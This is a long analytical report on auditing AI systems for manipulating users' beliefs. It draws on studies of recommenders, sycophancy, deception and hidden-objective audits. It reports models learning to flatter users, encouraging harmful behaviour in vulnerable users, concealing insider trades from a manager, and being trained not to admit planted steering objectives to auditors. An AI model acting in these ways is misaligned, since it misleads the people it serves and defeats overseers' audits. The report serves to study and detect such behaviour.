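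In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) simulated 1,000 users with political beliefs ranging from far left to far right. One recommender learned by trial and error to earn clicks, with no extra reward for any political direction, and it gathered users' beliefs into a few clusters. Sparr says this recommender had no incentive to shift beliefs, but it could have had one, because beliefs affected later clicks.

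A simpler recommender in the same thesis is better evidence of a belief shift that nobody aimed at. It tried different kinds of article for 25 steps, then kept showing each user the kind they had clicked on most. This rule involved no planning about beliefs, yet it moved users' opinions into seven narrow ranges.

In all these simulations, the researchers decided how people respond to what they see, so the results show that harmful side effects are possible, but not how common they are. Farquhar and colleagues accept that stability is an empirical question and a matter of degree. To check it, a developer would have to measure how far beliefs move from some baseline. A developer who trains a system not to aim at beliefs therefore still needs an effect-based test.

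### Penalising the shift itself

Carroll and colleagues, who introduced natural shifts as a baseline in their 2022 paper, also used them to train a recommender. The recommender earned points when users engaged with the items it chose. It earned extra points if users would also have valued those items under their original preferences, and under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. A recommender that remade its users' tastes would lose many of these extra points.

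The penalty worked in a simulation designed to reward manipulation. The results below are for a recommender trained to plan ahead.

| How the researchers scored the chosen items | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| By users' preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By users' original preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By users' preferences after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

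Engagement fell by about 30%, but the recommender offered things that users would have valued even if it had never influenced them. The method worked almost as well when the researchers trained the recommender on a model of users learned from past behaviour. That matters because no company has direct access to its users' preferences.

A penalty on the shift in belief covers side effects, which the path-specific objective does not, but it also covers good influence. Suppose the twenty-item assistant loses one point for every percentage point by which a reader departs from an initial belief of 50%. It would lose nothing by showing three items on each side, and 19 points by showing four for the policy and two against. Showing all twenty items would bring the reader to 84% and lose it 34 points, so the assistant would learn to withhold evidence. Similarly, a warning that two medicines are dangerous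 together would incur a large penalty because the person had believed they were safe.

The penalty can also give a system a reason to stop beliefs from changing. If a reader saw a persuasive report elsewhere and became more favourable to the policy, the assistant could reduce its penalty by showing objections until the reader was back at 50%. Carroll and colleagues say they do not want a recommender that works to keep preferences static. Adding natural shifts as a second reference point reduces the problem, but only with a good estimate of how people would have changed.

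The later paper *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) suggests that no choice of reference point fully solves this. Its example is a system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates conspiracy content at first, but once converted he wants it. If the system maximises the sum of his satisfaction at each moment, the first conspiracy item lowers its score by 100 points and each later one raises it by 100, so it converts him if there are more than two steps.

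Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents the conversion. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist at the start, the same objective makes the system keep showing him conspiracy theories, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. The paper calls this "reward lock-in". It compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. Under the cautious ones, doing nothing is the only acceptable choice in many settings.

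### How training on approval steers people

Developers commonly train chat assistants on people's ratings of their answers. Even if no developer intends it, this can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and flatter them at the expense of accuracy.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small model that Meta had already trained for safety and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In political conversations, the model inferred the user's opinion from the question and learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was. When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking, it learned to leave out the bad consequences.

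In therapy-style conversations, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations stopped the original model from lying about failed ticket bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking at all. All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that the smoking scenario was unrealistic because users who took the harmful option went on to enjoy it and give better ratings.

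The model may have aimed at some of these belief shifts even though no person wanted them. When it left out the dangers of smoking, it earned higher ratings because the user's decision changed, so changing the user's mind may have been a means to approval. By contrast, agreeing with a user's political opinion earns approval at once. The model would have the same reason to agree even if the opinion could not change, so any strengthening of the opinion is a side effect.

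The path-specific objective would not prevent this kind of sycophancy. Holding the user's political beliefs fixed in training removes the reward for changing them, but agreeing with them still earns a thumbs-up.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested how an AI's agreement affects people when everything it shows them is true. They asked 557 participants to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but a natural first guess is "numbers that increase by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it. Between rounds, a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another example.

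The chatbot could show 8-10-12 to confirm the guess "increases by two", or 2-8-14 to contradict it. Both fit the true rule. Some participants instead got random sets of even numbers, and others got a chatbot with no instructions about how to choose examples.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
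| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Although nobody told it to make people more confident, the chatbot without instructions had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Batista and Griffiths don't know why. It may have learned that agreement gets higher ratings, or it may have treated a stated guess as a request for supporting examples.

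This is the closest experimental match to the twenty-item assistant, and the verdict again depends on the baseline. The uninstructed chatbot shifted participants' confidence by about five points from their initial ratings, which a ten-point limit would allow, but by 62 points relative to the group shown random examples. The 62-point figure is less certain because 16.1% of the random group gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The task was also abstract, and little depended on the answer.

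The paper also proves that perfectly rational people can be misled in this way if they take the examples for an unbiased sample. Let h be a possible rule, d₀ the evidence a person starts with, and d₁ an example that the chatbot picks to fit the person's guess. If people's guesses are spread in proportion to how likely each rule is, given d₀, then on average

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The group as a whole gets no closer to the truth, but each person who keeps receiving examples that fit their guess becomes more sure of it. If the twenty-item assistant did the same, both supporters and opponents of the policy would become firmer in their views, while the average belief stayed the same.

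People respond similarly when the subject is their own lives. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a real conflict with an AI model over eight rounds. Sycophantic models left participants more convinced they were in the right and less willing to make amends. Batista and Griffiths note that participants also rated the sycophantic models as less biased. User ratings may therefore reward sycophancy when a developer would want them to reveal it.

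### Fault without intention

In April 2025, an OpenAI update unintentionally made the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT try to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It began to reverse the update three days after completing the release.

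An intent-based rule would not cover such a case if the company's account is right. But the law recognises kinds of fault that fall short of intention, and philosophers have proposed others. The table applies four of these kinds to a developer whose assistant picks the six shortest items and moves readers from 50% to 69%.

| Standard | Facts that would put the developer at fault |
|---|---|
| Foreseen side effect | A trial showed the 19-point shift, and the developer released the assistant anyway |
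| Recklessness | An engineer warned that short items might favour the policy, and the developer released the assistant without checking |
| Negligence | Nobody thought of the risk, but a reasonable developer would have tested for it |
| Indifference | The developer chose short items because they kept people reading, and did not care whether they gave readers good reasons |

#### Foreseen side effects and double effect

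A developer who knows about the shift could argue that it was only a side effect of fitting the answer on a phone screen. Philosophers assess this kind of defence using the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine sometimes permits a person to cause a grave harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, but prohibits causing the same harm as a means to that end.

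Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* lists four conditions for this permission: the end must be justified, the means must be justified, the person must not intend the bad result, and the good must be in proportion to the bad. The developer meets the first three, since there is nothing wrong with short answers or short items. The fourth is harder to meet because a tidy screen is a small benefit, and six items chosen at random might fit almost as well. The defence would be stronger if people needed the answer in an emergency and had only seconds to read it.

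The doctrine concerns harms, so applying it to beliefs requires someone to decide whether moving a reader from 50% to 69% is a harm and, if so, how serious. The effect-based draft was written to avoid that judgement.

Critics doubt that the distinction between means and side effects matters as much as the doctrine of double effect implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) also raises the question of whether the doctrine explains as much as its defenders claim. The philosophers Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon argue that a person's intention usually bears on how we judge the person, not on whether the act is permissible. On their view, if it is wrong to give readers a lopsided selection of six items, it is wrong whether the developer wanted to win supporters or keep the screen tidy.

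Jonathan Bennett argued that a bomber who kills civilians to demoralise the enemy needs them only to seem dead until the war ends, so he could claim not to intend their deaths. The builder of a system that alarms people to keep them reading could similarly claim not to intend the change in their beliefs.

#### Recklessness and negligence

Someone is reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it without good reason. The engineer's warning in the table is plausible, because a slogan in favour of a policy is often shorter than a careful objection to it. A recklessness standard would cover the developer who ignored the warning, even if nobody knew the shift would happen. But the standard has a perverse effect, because a company that never discusses such risks, or never writes them down, is harder to catch than one that does.

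A negligence rule closes this gap by judging developers on what they should have known, which changes as knowledge spreads. OpenAI released its update about five months after Williams and colleagues reported that training on thumbs-up ratings could make a model extremely sycophantic. Their experiments used small models and simulated users, so they did not prove that the same would happen in ChatGPT, but they gave developers a reason to test for it.

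According to OpenAI's own account, staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and some expert testers felt that the new model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update because the users who tried it liked it. But its standard tests looked good, and the testers' concerns were mostly about tone. This looks more like negligence than recklessness, although the account has no information on whether users' beliefs changed, or by how much.

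A negligence standard also has to define reasonable care. For the twenty-item assistant, that might mean testing the selection rule on a hundred questions and comparing readers' beliefs with those of people who saw six items chosen at random. A developer could run this test, find an average shift of two points, and still release an assistant that shifts readers' beliefs by 19 points on a question the test did not include. Nobody would be at fault, even though the effect on those readers would be the same as if the developer had been careless.

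For cases like this, an effect-based rule could require the developer to correct the assistant once someone has measured the shift, but penalize only a developer who was at fault. This makes the verdict in the third row of the first table easier to accept, because a developer who caused a shift innocently would not be punished.

#### Indifference to reasons

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, proposes that influence is manipulative if it aims at some effect and the aim of revealing reasons to the other person does not explain the choice of method. Klenk's example of unwitting manipulation is a website owner who uses software to test several designs and automatically adopt the one that sells most. The winning design may rely on tricks that the owner never noticed.

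An aim can come from a system's function rather than from anyone's intention. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk applies this to a video recommender that exists to keep people watching. It would recommend an extremist video if that kept them watching, regardless of whether the video gave them any reason to watch.

Whether selecting the six shortest items counts as manipulation then depends on the purpose of the selection. If the purpose is only to fit the answer on the screen, the developer is not trying to influence anyone, and the standard does not apply. If it is to keep people reading, the selection has the function of influencing them without regard to the quality of their reasons, so it is manipulative. An assistant trained purely on approval is manipulative for the same reason.

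This covers much of what the intent-based draft misses, but it also counts some harmless influence as manipulation. Klenk considers a politician manipulative if he gives voters sound arguments only because they win elections. By the same logic, an assistant that showed a fair selection of evidence only because users rated it highly would be manipulative, even if its readers came to believe exactly what the full record would have led them to believe.

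To make the standard usable, Klenk suggests comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons, and treating a difference as a sign of indifference. For the policy question, someone would first have to decide which six items reveal the reasons best, which is close to choosing a baseline. Klenk also sees a risk that every generative AI system will fail the test, since such systems produce likely text whether or not it gives anyone a reason. A developer could respond by adding a twenty-first item, a strong new objection that is long and that readers dislike. If the assistant starts to include it anyway, the quality of the reasons is affecting the selection.

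## Auditing a system's aims

An auditor who claims that the twenty-item assistant broke an intent-based rule has to show that the expected effect on the reader's opinion influenced which items it selected. A lopsided answer isn't enough, because chance or a preference for short items could also produce one. Under the narrower version of the rule, which permits tutors and safety warnings, the auditor also has to show that the assistant would have pushed the same conclusion if the evidence had supported the opposite one. A case against the developer or the deployer depends instead on what people wanted when they trained, chose or instructed the model.

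Evidence of an assistant's aims can come from company records, its behaviour when one circumstance changes, its written reasoning, or its internal activity. Behavioural tests require little more than permission to send the assistant many messages. The other kinds of evidence usually require the company's cooperation or a legal power to compel it.

### Training objectives and company records

Records are the best evidence of what people intended. If the ministry tested ten assistants and a memo recommends the one whose readers most favoured the policy afterwards, the memo shows the ministry's aim, whatever happens inside the assistant. A deployer's instructions may be just as clear, but they may state only a goal, such as higher enrolment. In JANUS, a goal like that was enough to slant the summaries.

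The training objective shows what the developer rewarded, which helps establish whether the model had an incentive to change beliefs. Carroll and colleagues warn that the objective alone is often not enough, because a model may copy habits from its training text and repeated retraining can add pressures that the objective does not show. For example, a company might train a recommender only to win the next click, but then repeatedly retrain and adjust it, keeping whatever earns the most. This could favour slow changes in users that the objective never rewarded. An auditor would therefore also want the training data and the company's reasons for rejecting earlier versions.

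Carroll and colleagues note that companies rarely let outside researchers study a working recommender, since the findings could damage the company's reputation. A court can order disclosure, but intent remains hard to prove, and there is little precedent on what would prove it in an algorithm. Citing the legal scholar Lauren Willis, they report that most US laws on deceptive trading do not require proof of intent, but courts still treat intent as key evidence.

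### Fixing the outcome

A behavioural test avoids the need for records. Ward and colleagues propose one in which the auditor guarantees the supposed outcome and watches whether the system changes course. Let Γ(M) be the policy that the system adopts in its normal circumstances, M. Let M_Y be the same circumstances with a set of outcomes, Y, fixed at the values that this policy would have produced. The system behaviourally intends those outcomes if

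Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M_Y)

and if fixing fewer outcomes, or fixing them in fewer situations, would have left its policy unchanged.

Ward and colleagues tried this on GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. In one trial, a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Guaranteeing medical help changed the answer, which is evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

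In another trial, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked for breakfast ideas, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user's question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 agreed that a banana was a good choice and stopped hinting. It kept hinting if the question mentioned an apple instead. GPT-4 therefore intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple". The researchers then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user towards "monkey" first, and towards "banana" once that had worked. The test can therefore also detect outcomes that a system pursues as a means to another outcome.

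The last trial went wrong. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives, because it refused once the user claimed to know how.

Ward and colleagues give two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with explosives until the user named them, in which case it never intended to teach anyone to make them. Or it may have made the connection from the start, and the extra sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless, in which case the teaching might have been intentional. Under either explanation, the sentence that was supposed to hold one outcome fixed also changed something else.

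The test has two further weaknesses. It can attribute intentions to almost anything that adapts, including a thermostat that stops heating a warm room. A full test would also have to check every smaller set of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues say is infeasible in practice. Without that check, a change in the system's behavior shows that the outcome mattered, but doesn't show that the auditor has isolated the right one.

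### What a misleading answer does not prove

Researchers can also make mistakes by inferring a system's aim from an answer alone. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a program that flips two coins. One determines whether it trades on inside information, and the other whether it admits this. A quarter of the time, the program trades and conceals it. This looks like deceit, although nothing in the program depends on what anyone will believe. Shkolnikov names four such errors, which apply to slanted selections of information as well as to false statements.

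| Error | What the researcher wrongly concludes | In the twenty-item example |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | A later report describes a choice or reason that already existed | Asked afterwards, the assistant gives a reason that played no part in its selection |
| Selection misattribution | The model preferred the answer it gave | The model rated a balanced six higher, but random sampling produced a slanted six |
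| Utility misattribution | The model preferred an answer because it would mislead someone | The model preferred the slanted six because they were short |
| Emergence misattribution | The model developed the strategy by itself | The ministry had told the model to leave out the costs |

The second error is possible because a language model only scores the possible next words, and a separate sampling step then picks one, often partly at random. Shkolnikov used two models with public weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, so that he could read the scores directly. He showed them an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. The sampling step could produce the false answer in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false, so an auditor should give little weight to a single answer.

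Shkolnikov varied what the recipient knew to test whether a model conceals something because of its effect on the recipient. Each model played an automated trader that had bought shares after receiving a confidential tip about a merger. A manager then asked whether it had received non-public information before the announcement. In one version the manager knew nothing about the source of the trade, and in the other she had already seen the tip. The trader's profits did not depend on whether it admitted receiving the tip.

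On average, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not already know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. When the honest answer was "yes", as with "Did non-public information reach you before the announcement?", the difference was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. When the honest answer was "no", as with "Was the merger unknown to you until it was announced publicly?", it was 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen. An auditor who asked only the second kind of question might have missed the difference in Qwen.

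The experiment is good evidence that the recipient's knowledge affected the models' answers, but it does not show why. A follow-up varied what records the manager held and whether she would read the report. The first run failed its checks on whether the models had taken in these details, and the second could not establish that the effect occurred because the models expected the manager's beliefs to change. The models might have learned that people usually admit what the other person already knows, and answered accordingly without predicting anyone's beliefs.

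A goal in the instructions does not establish the system's aim either. Telling the trader to maximise quarterly returns raised Gemma's inclination to conceal the tip by 12 points when concealment protected the trader's gains, and by 3 points when concealment forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models did not reliably register the payoffs. If the pattern is real, an assistant told to "increase support" might slant its answers even where this would lose support, so the auditor could not assume that every slant was a means to the stated goal.

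Specific instructions had a larger effect. Adding a tactic, presenting the trade as the result of public analysis, raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with giving only a goal and a motive for concealment. When the instructions contain neither a goal nor a tactic, the strategy might still come from the training data, and Shkolnikov knows of no experiment that has traced deception to a model's own objective. The intent-based draft does not require that proof to hold a deployer responsible for a tactic it wrote.

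### A test for the twenty-item assistant

These results suggest a way to test the assistant. The auditor gives it the twenty items and a description of the reader, asks it to choose six, and repeats this with different descriptions. If the description says that the reader already holds the belief and will keep it whatever they read, an assistant that slants its selection only to win support has no reason to do so.

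That comparison is not enough by itself, because an assistant that flatters readers would also change its selection once it had an opinion to agree with. The auditor should therefore add a reader who is certain to oppose the policy, and a comparable policy with eight items in favour and twelve against. The table gives the selections expected from five kinds of assistant.

| What drives the selection | Undecided reader | Reader certain to support the policy | Reader certain to oppose it | Undecided reader, evidence reversed |
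|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning support | Favours the policy | No reason to slant | No reason to slant | Favours the policy |
| Pleasing the reader | No clear slant | Favours the policy | Opposes the policy | No clear slant |
| Informing the reader | Leans in favour | Hard to predict | Hard to predict | Leans against |
| Brevity | Six shortest | Six shortest | Six shortest | Six shortest |
| A habit of putting good news first | Favours the policy | Favours the policy | Favours the policy | Favours the policy |

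Only the assistant in the first row favours the policy whichever way the evidence points but stops favouring it when the reader's opinion cannot change. The test does not flag an assistant that slants its answers out of habit, as the last row shows.

The translation trial shows why every description should mention the reader's opinion of the policy. If only one description did, the assistant might change its selection because the word "support" made the request seem political. Another control, like the apple in the banana trial, would describe a reader who is certain about an unrelated policy. The auditor should also ask the assistant, in a separate copy of the conversation, what the reader believes. If the assistant answers incorrectly, the comparison is uninformative.

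The assistant's answers are randomly sampled, so the auditor needs many of them. Suppose the assistant favours the policy in 60% of its answers to undecided readers and 50% of its answers to committed supporters. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 390 answers for each kind of reader.

The auditor should use prompts that cover many policies and phrasings, because answers to a single prompt would show only how the assistant responds to that prompt. A language model can produce the answers in minutes, so this is much cheaper than surveying readers.

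Carroll and colleagues describe a complementary approach, based on earlier work that identifies agents by how they adapt when the effects of their actions change. The auditor could tell the assistant that one reader distrusts statistics and another distrusts personal stories. If the assistant then gives the first reader favourable stories and the second favourable statistics, it is adapting in a way that preserves its influence, which is harder to explain as a reaction to one word in the prompt.

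### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor may be able to read it directly or get it from the company's logs. This reasoning can appear to reveal what the model intends. In the "monkey" trial, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to write down its internal reasoning, and it wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first. Its behaviour matched what it wrote, which makes the reasoning more credible.

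Explanations a model gives afterwards are much weaker evidence. Shkolnikov told two models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which one they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. Every run had the same transcript before the question, and therefore the same state, so no particular choice could have existed beforehand. When the instructions named a secret choice, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9%.

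The models' reasons followed the same pattern. After random sampling produced a choice, the models' explanations justified it. When the researcher supplied both a choice and a reason at the start, the models repeated that reason. A ministry's assistant that says it chose its six items because they were "the most relevant" may therefore be producing a plausible justification for a selection it can see in the conversation.

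Reasoning written before the answer can influence the answer because the model processes it first, but it may also contain a decision that the model has, in effect, already made. In Shkolnikov's trading experiment, about 87% of the reasoning passages stated the eventual answer before he measured the model's preference, so the measurement partly tested whether the model would repeat an answer it had already given. When he cut each passage off before it stated the answer, supplying the tactic still raised concealment by about 36 points in Gemma and 29 in Qwen.

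Citing two papers from 2023, Shkolnikov concludes that a model's account of itself gives no privileged access to what caused its answer. An auditor can still use written reasoning as a lead. If the model writes in its reasoning that a cost figure would put the reader off, and then omits the figure, the auditor can delete that sentence, let the model continue, and check whether the figure appears in the new answer. If the reasoning gives only relevance as the reason for the omission, the auditor has learned little about whether the reader's expected opinion influenced it.

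### Searching for hidden objectives

Researchers can measure how well audits work by planting an objective in a model and asking someone else to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. In another 2025 study, auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

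Sheshadri and colleagues made the exercise repeatable by training 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Several of these are ways of steering beliefs, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or summarising information in self-promoting ways. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to their behaviour. They report that models that had learned from documents describing their behaviour admitted to it on about 51% of test prompts before this training and on as few as 2% afterwards.

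An automated investigator running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made up to ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any were right.

| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Access required | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Messages and deployer-style instructions | 35.5% |
| A helper that writes varied openings for the model's replies | Control over how a reply begins | 51.6% |
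| A helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | Control over the chat format | 53.2% |
| A helper that gets the model to continue plain text | Control over the chat format | 58.0% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | The model's internals | 22.3% |

The five tools that used models' internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. The honesty tool made models admit to faults they did not have, so the investigator followed false leads. On the hardest group of models, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools.

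Some tools made a large difference in particular cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a specific law came up. In the easiest version of this model, ordinary chat exposed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable features raised this to 8, because it revealed features related to AI governance and gave the investigator a subject to ask about. A separate model trained to describe internal activity in words raised it to 14. But two of the tools that needed no access to the internals reached 15.

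A successful run in this benchmark would not be enough evidence to accuse a model. The investigator had ten guesses and worked from the premise that there was something to find. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the results do not show how often the investigator would accuse a model without one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test that included two harmless models. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model, but the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

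Finding a behaviour also does not prove an aim. A model that argues against AI regulation may be trying to change readers' minds, or it may have learned to imitate sceptical text. To prove an aim by applying Ward and colleagues' test to the model's internals, an auditor would have to find where the model represents the reader's expected opinion, alter that representation, and check whether this changes what the model selects. Researchers have found that models trained on transcripts of a board game can represent the state of the board, but Carroll and colleagues caution that a system may divide up the world differently from people. Its planning might then not look like planning to influence anyone's mind, even if that is the result.

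### What outside reviewers can rule out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment, meaning harmful aims or tendencies, that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. It addresses misalignment that appears only in certain contexts in a separate argument. The report lists as limitations that such cases may be harder to find than Anthropic expects, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. An assistant that slants its answers on one policy would be an example of context-dependent misalignment.

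METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or training had made the models safe. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

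That reasoning offers little reassurance about belief steering. A model that is unable to cause a catastrophe could still choose six convenient facts out of twenty, which small models can do. Anthropic has spent years looking for dangerous aims. If reviewers cannot confidently rule those out, they are unlikely to be able to rule out a mild preference about one policy.

The review also shows that access to non-public information can change reviewers' conclusions. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Anthropic also supplied extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated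 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. Because that review concerned AI that speeds up AI research, it is evidence about the value of access but not about models' aims.

Even with more access, auditors could not be sure that a model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real instructions, tools and code from deployed systems. Their average score for how hard audit conversations are to tell from real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but how often models exploited flaws in their tasks did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about coding audits, but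 most of the conversations were still distinguishable from real use, and the study did not test political answers.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) sees a more basic problem: companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could verify or falsify. She adds that when a model does well on a published alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught it to do well on such tests. An outsider could not audit a claim as vague as "Our assistant does not manipulate people", but could test "Our assistant selects the same evidence for undecided readers as for committed supporters" on policies the company has not seen.

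### Which claims an auditor can prove now

The easiest claim to prove is that a deployer or developer intended to change beliefs, if they left a record of it. The ministry's memo or an instruction to leave out the costs would be enough, and the auditor wouldn't need a theory of how the model works. An auditor with full access to the training set-up can often also show that a developer rewarded changes in belief. This proves that training created an incentive to change beliefs, but it doesn't prove that anyone at the company wanted those changes or that the model learned to pursue them.

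An auditor can establish a narrower claim about the assistant itself, limited to a particular version and set of instructions. The claim is that, across many policies, the assistant favours the deployer's side whichever way the evidence points, but stops doing so when the reader's opinion cannot change. This behaviour meets the behavioural definition of intention, and to test for it the auditor only needs to be able to send messages and set instructions. The case is strongest when the slant disappears after the auditor removes the deployer's goal. When there is no such goal to remove, the auditor has to rule out more explanations, including flattery and learned caution about politics.

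Nobody can yet prove from one answer that an assistant chose what to include in order to persuade the reader, because random sampling or a general tendency in the model's answers could have produced the same selection. Nor can anyone prove that a model has no aim to steer beliefs on any subject. An enforceable intent-based rule would therefore have to judge a version of a system by its pattern of answers, and could not require a developer to certify that its model has no hidden aims.

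## Auditing a system's effects on beliefs

An auditor can apply the effect-based rule to the twenty-item assistant without knowing why it picked its six items. The auditor asks readers how likely the policy is to reduce accidents, then randomly assigns them to the ministry's assistant or to a baseline, such as six relevant items chosen at random. Afterward, the auditor asks the same question again. The difference between the groups' averages is an estimate of the belief shift. The procedure is the same for a list sorted by date and for a language model whose workings nobody understands.

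The main cost of an audit is finding readers, paying them and questioning them twice. A reader who has taken part once can't serve as a fresh reader on the same policy.

### Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation

Google DeepMind ran nine experiments of this kind on its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, and published the results in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (March 2026). The 10,101 participants lived in the United States (3,749), the United Kingdom (3,590) and India (2,762). Each considered a national policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two fictitious food supplements.

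Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, either exchanged at least five messages with the model or turned over six cards with written arguments, and then rated their view again. To test whether people would act on their final view, the researchers offered them a petition to sign or an adviser to consult, and a chance to give up part of their bonus payment for the cause, investment or supplement they now preferred.

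Some participants talked with a version of the model told to use particular manipulative cues in pursuit of a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy. Others talked with a version that had the same kind of covert goal but was not told to use cues, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A second language model checked every reply in the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, attacks on other groups and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the version told to use them and 8.8% from the other.

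The table shows how the two versions compared with the cards and with each other. "No clear difference" means the differences were not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view grew stronger | Both versions beat the cards, with no clear difference between them | The version told to use cues did best, then the other version, then the cards | The version without cue instructions did worse than the cards |
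| View changed sides | Both versions beat the cards, with no clear difference between them | Both versions beat the cards, with no clear difference between them | The version told to use cues beat both the other version and the cards |
| Signed the petition or asked for an adviser | Both versions beat the cards, with no clear difference between them | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gave up money | No clear difference | Both versions beat the cards, with no clear difference between them | No clear difference |

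On public policy, one version used manipulative cues more than three times as often as the other without having a significantly larger effect. The cues may still have had some effect. If the participants were evenly divided, about 1,100 people talked with each version about policy, and perhaps half of them counted towards each measure of belief. With groups of that size, a difference of up to about eight percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. In finance and health, the cues do seem to have increased the effect, though the researchers did not count them there because they had checked the judging model only on policy conversations.

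People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. For example, the model may have appealed to fear or guilt because people were already resisting.

The policy results don't show whether having a goal matters, because both versions had a covert goal and the experiment compared two techniques for pursuing it. Testing that would require a third version with no goal. An intent-based rule would forbid both versions, while a ban on manipulative cues would mainly affect one, although their effects on policy beliefs were hard to tell apart.

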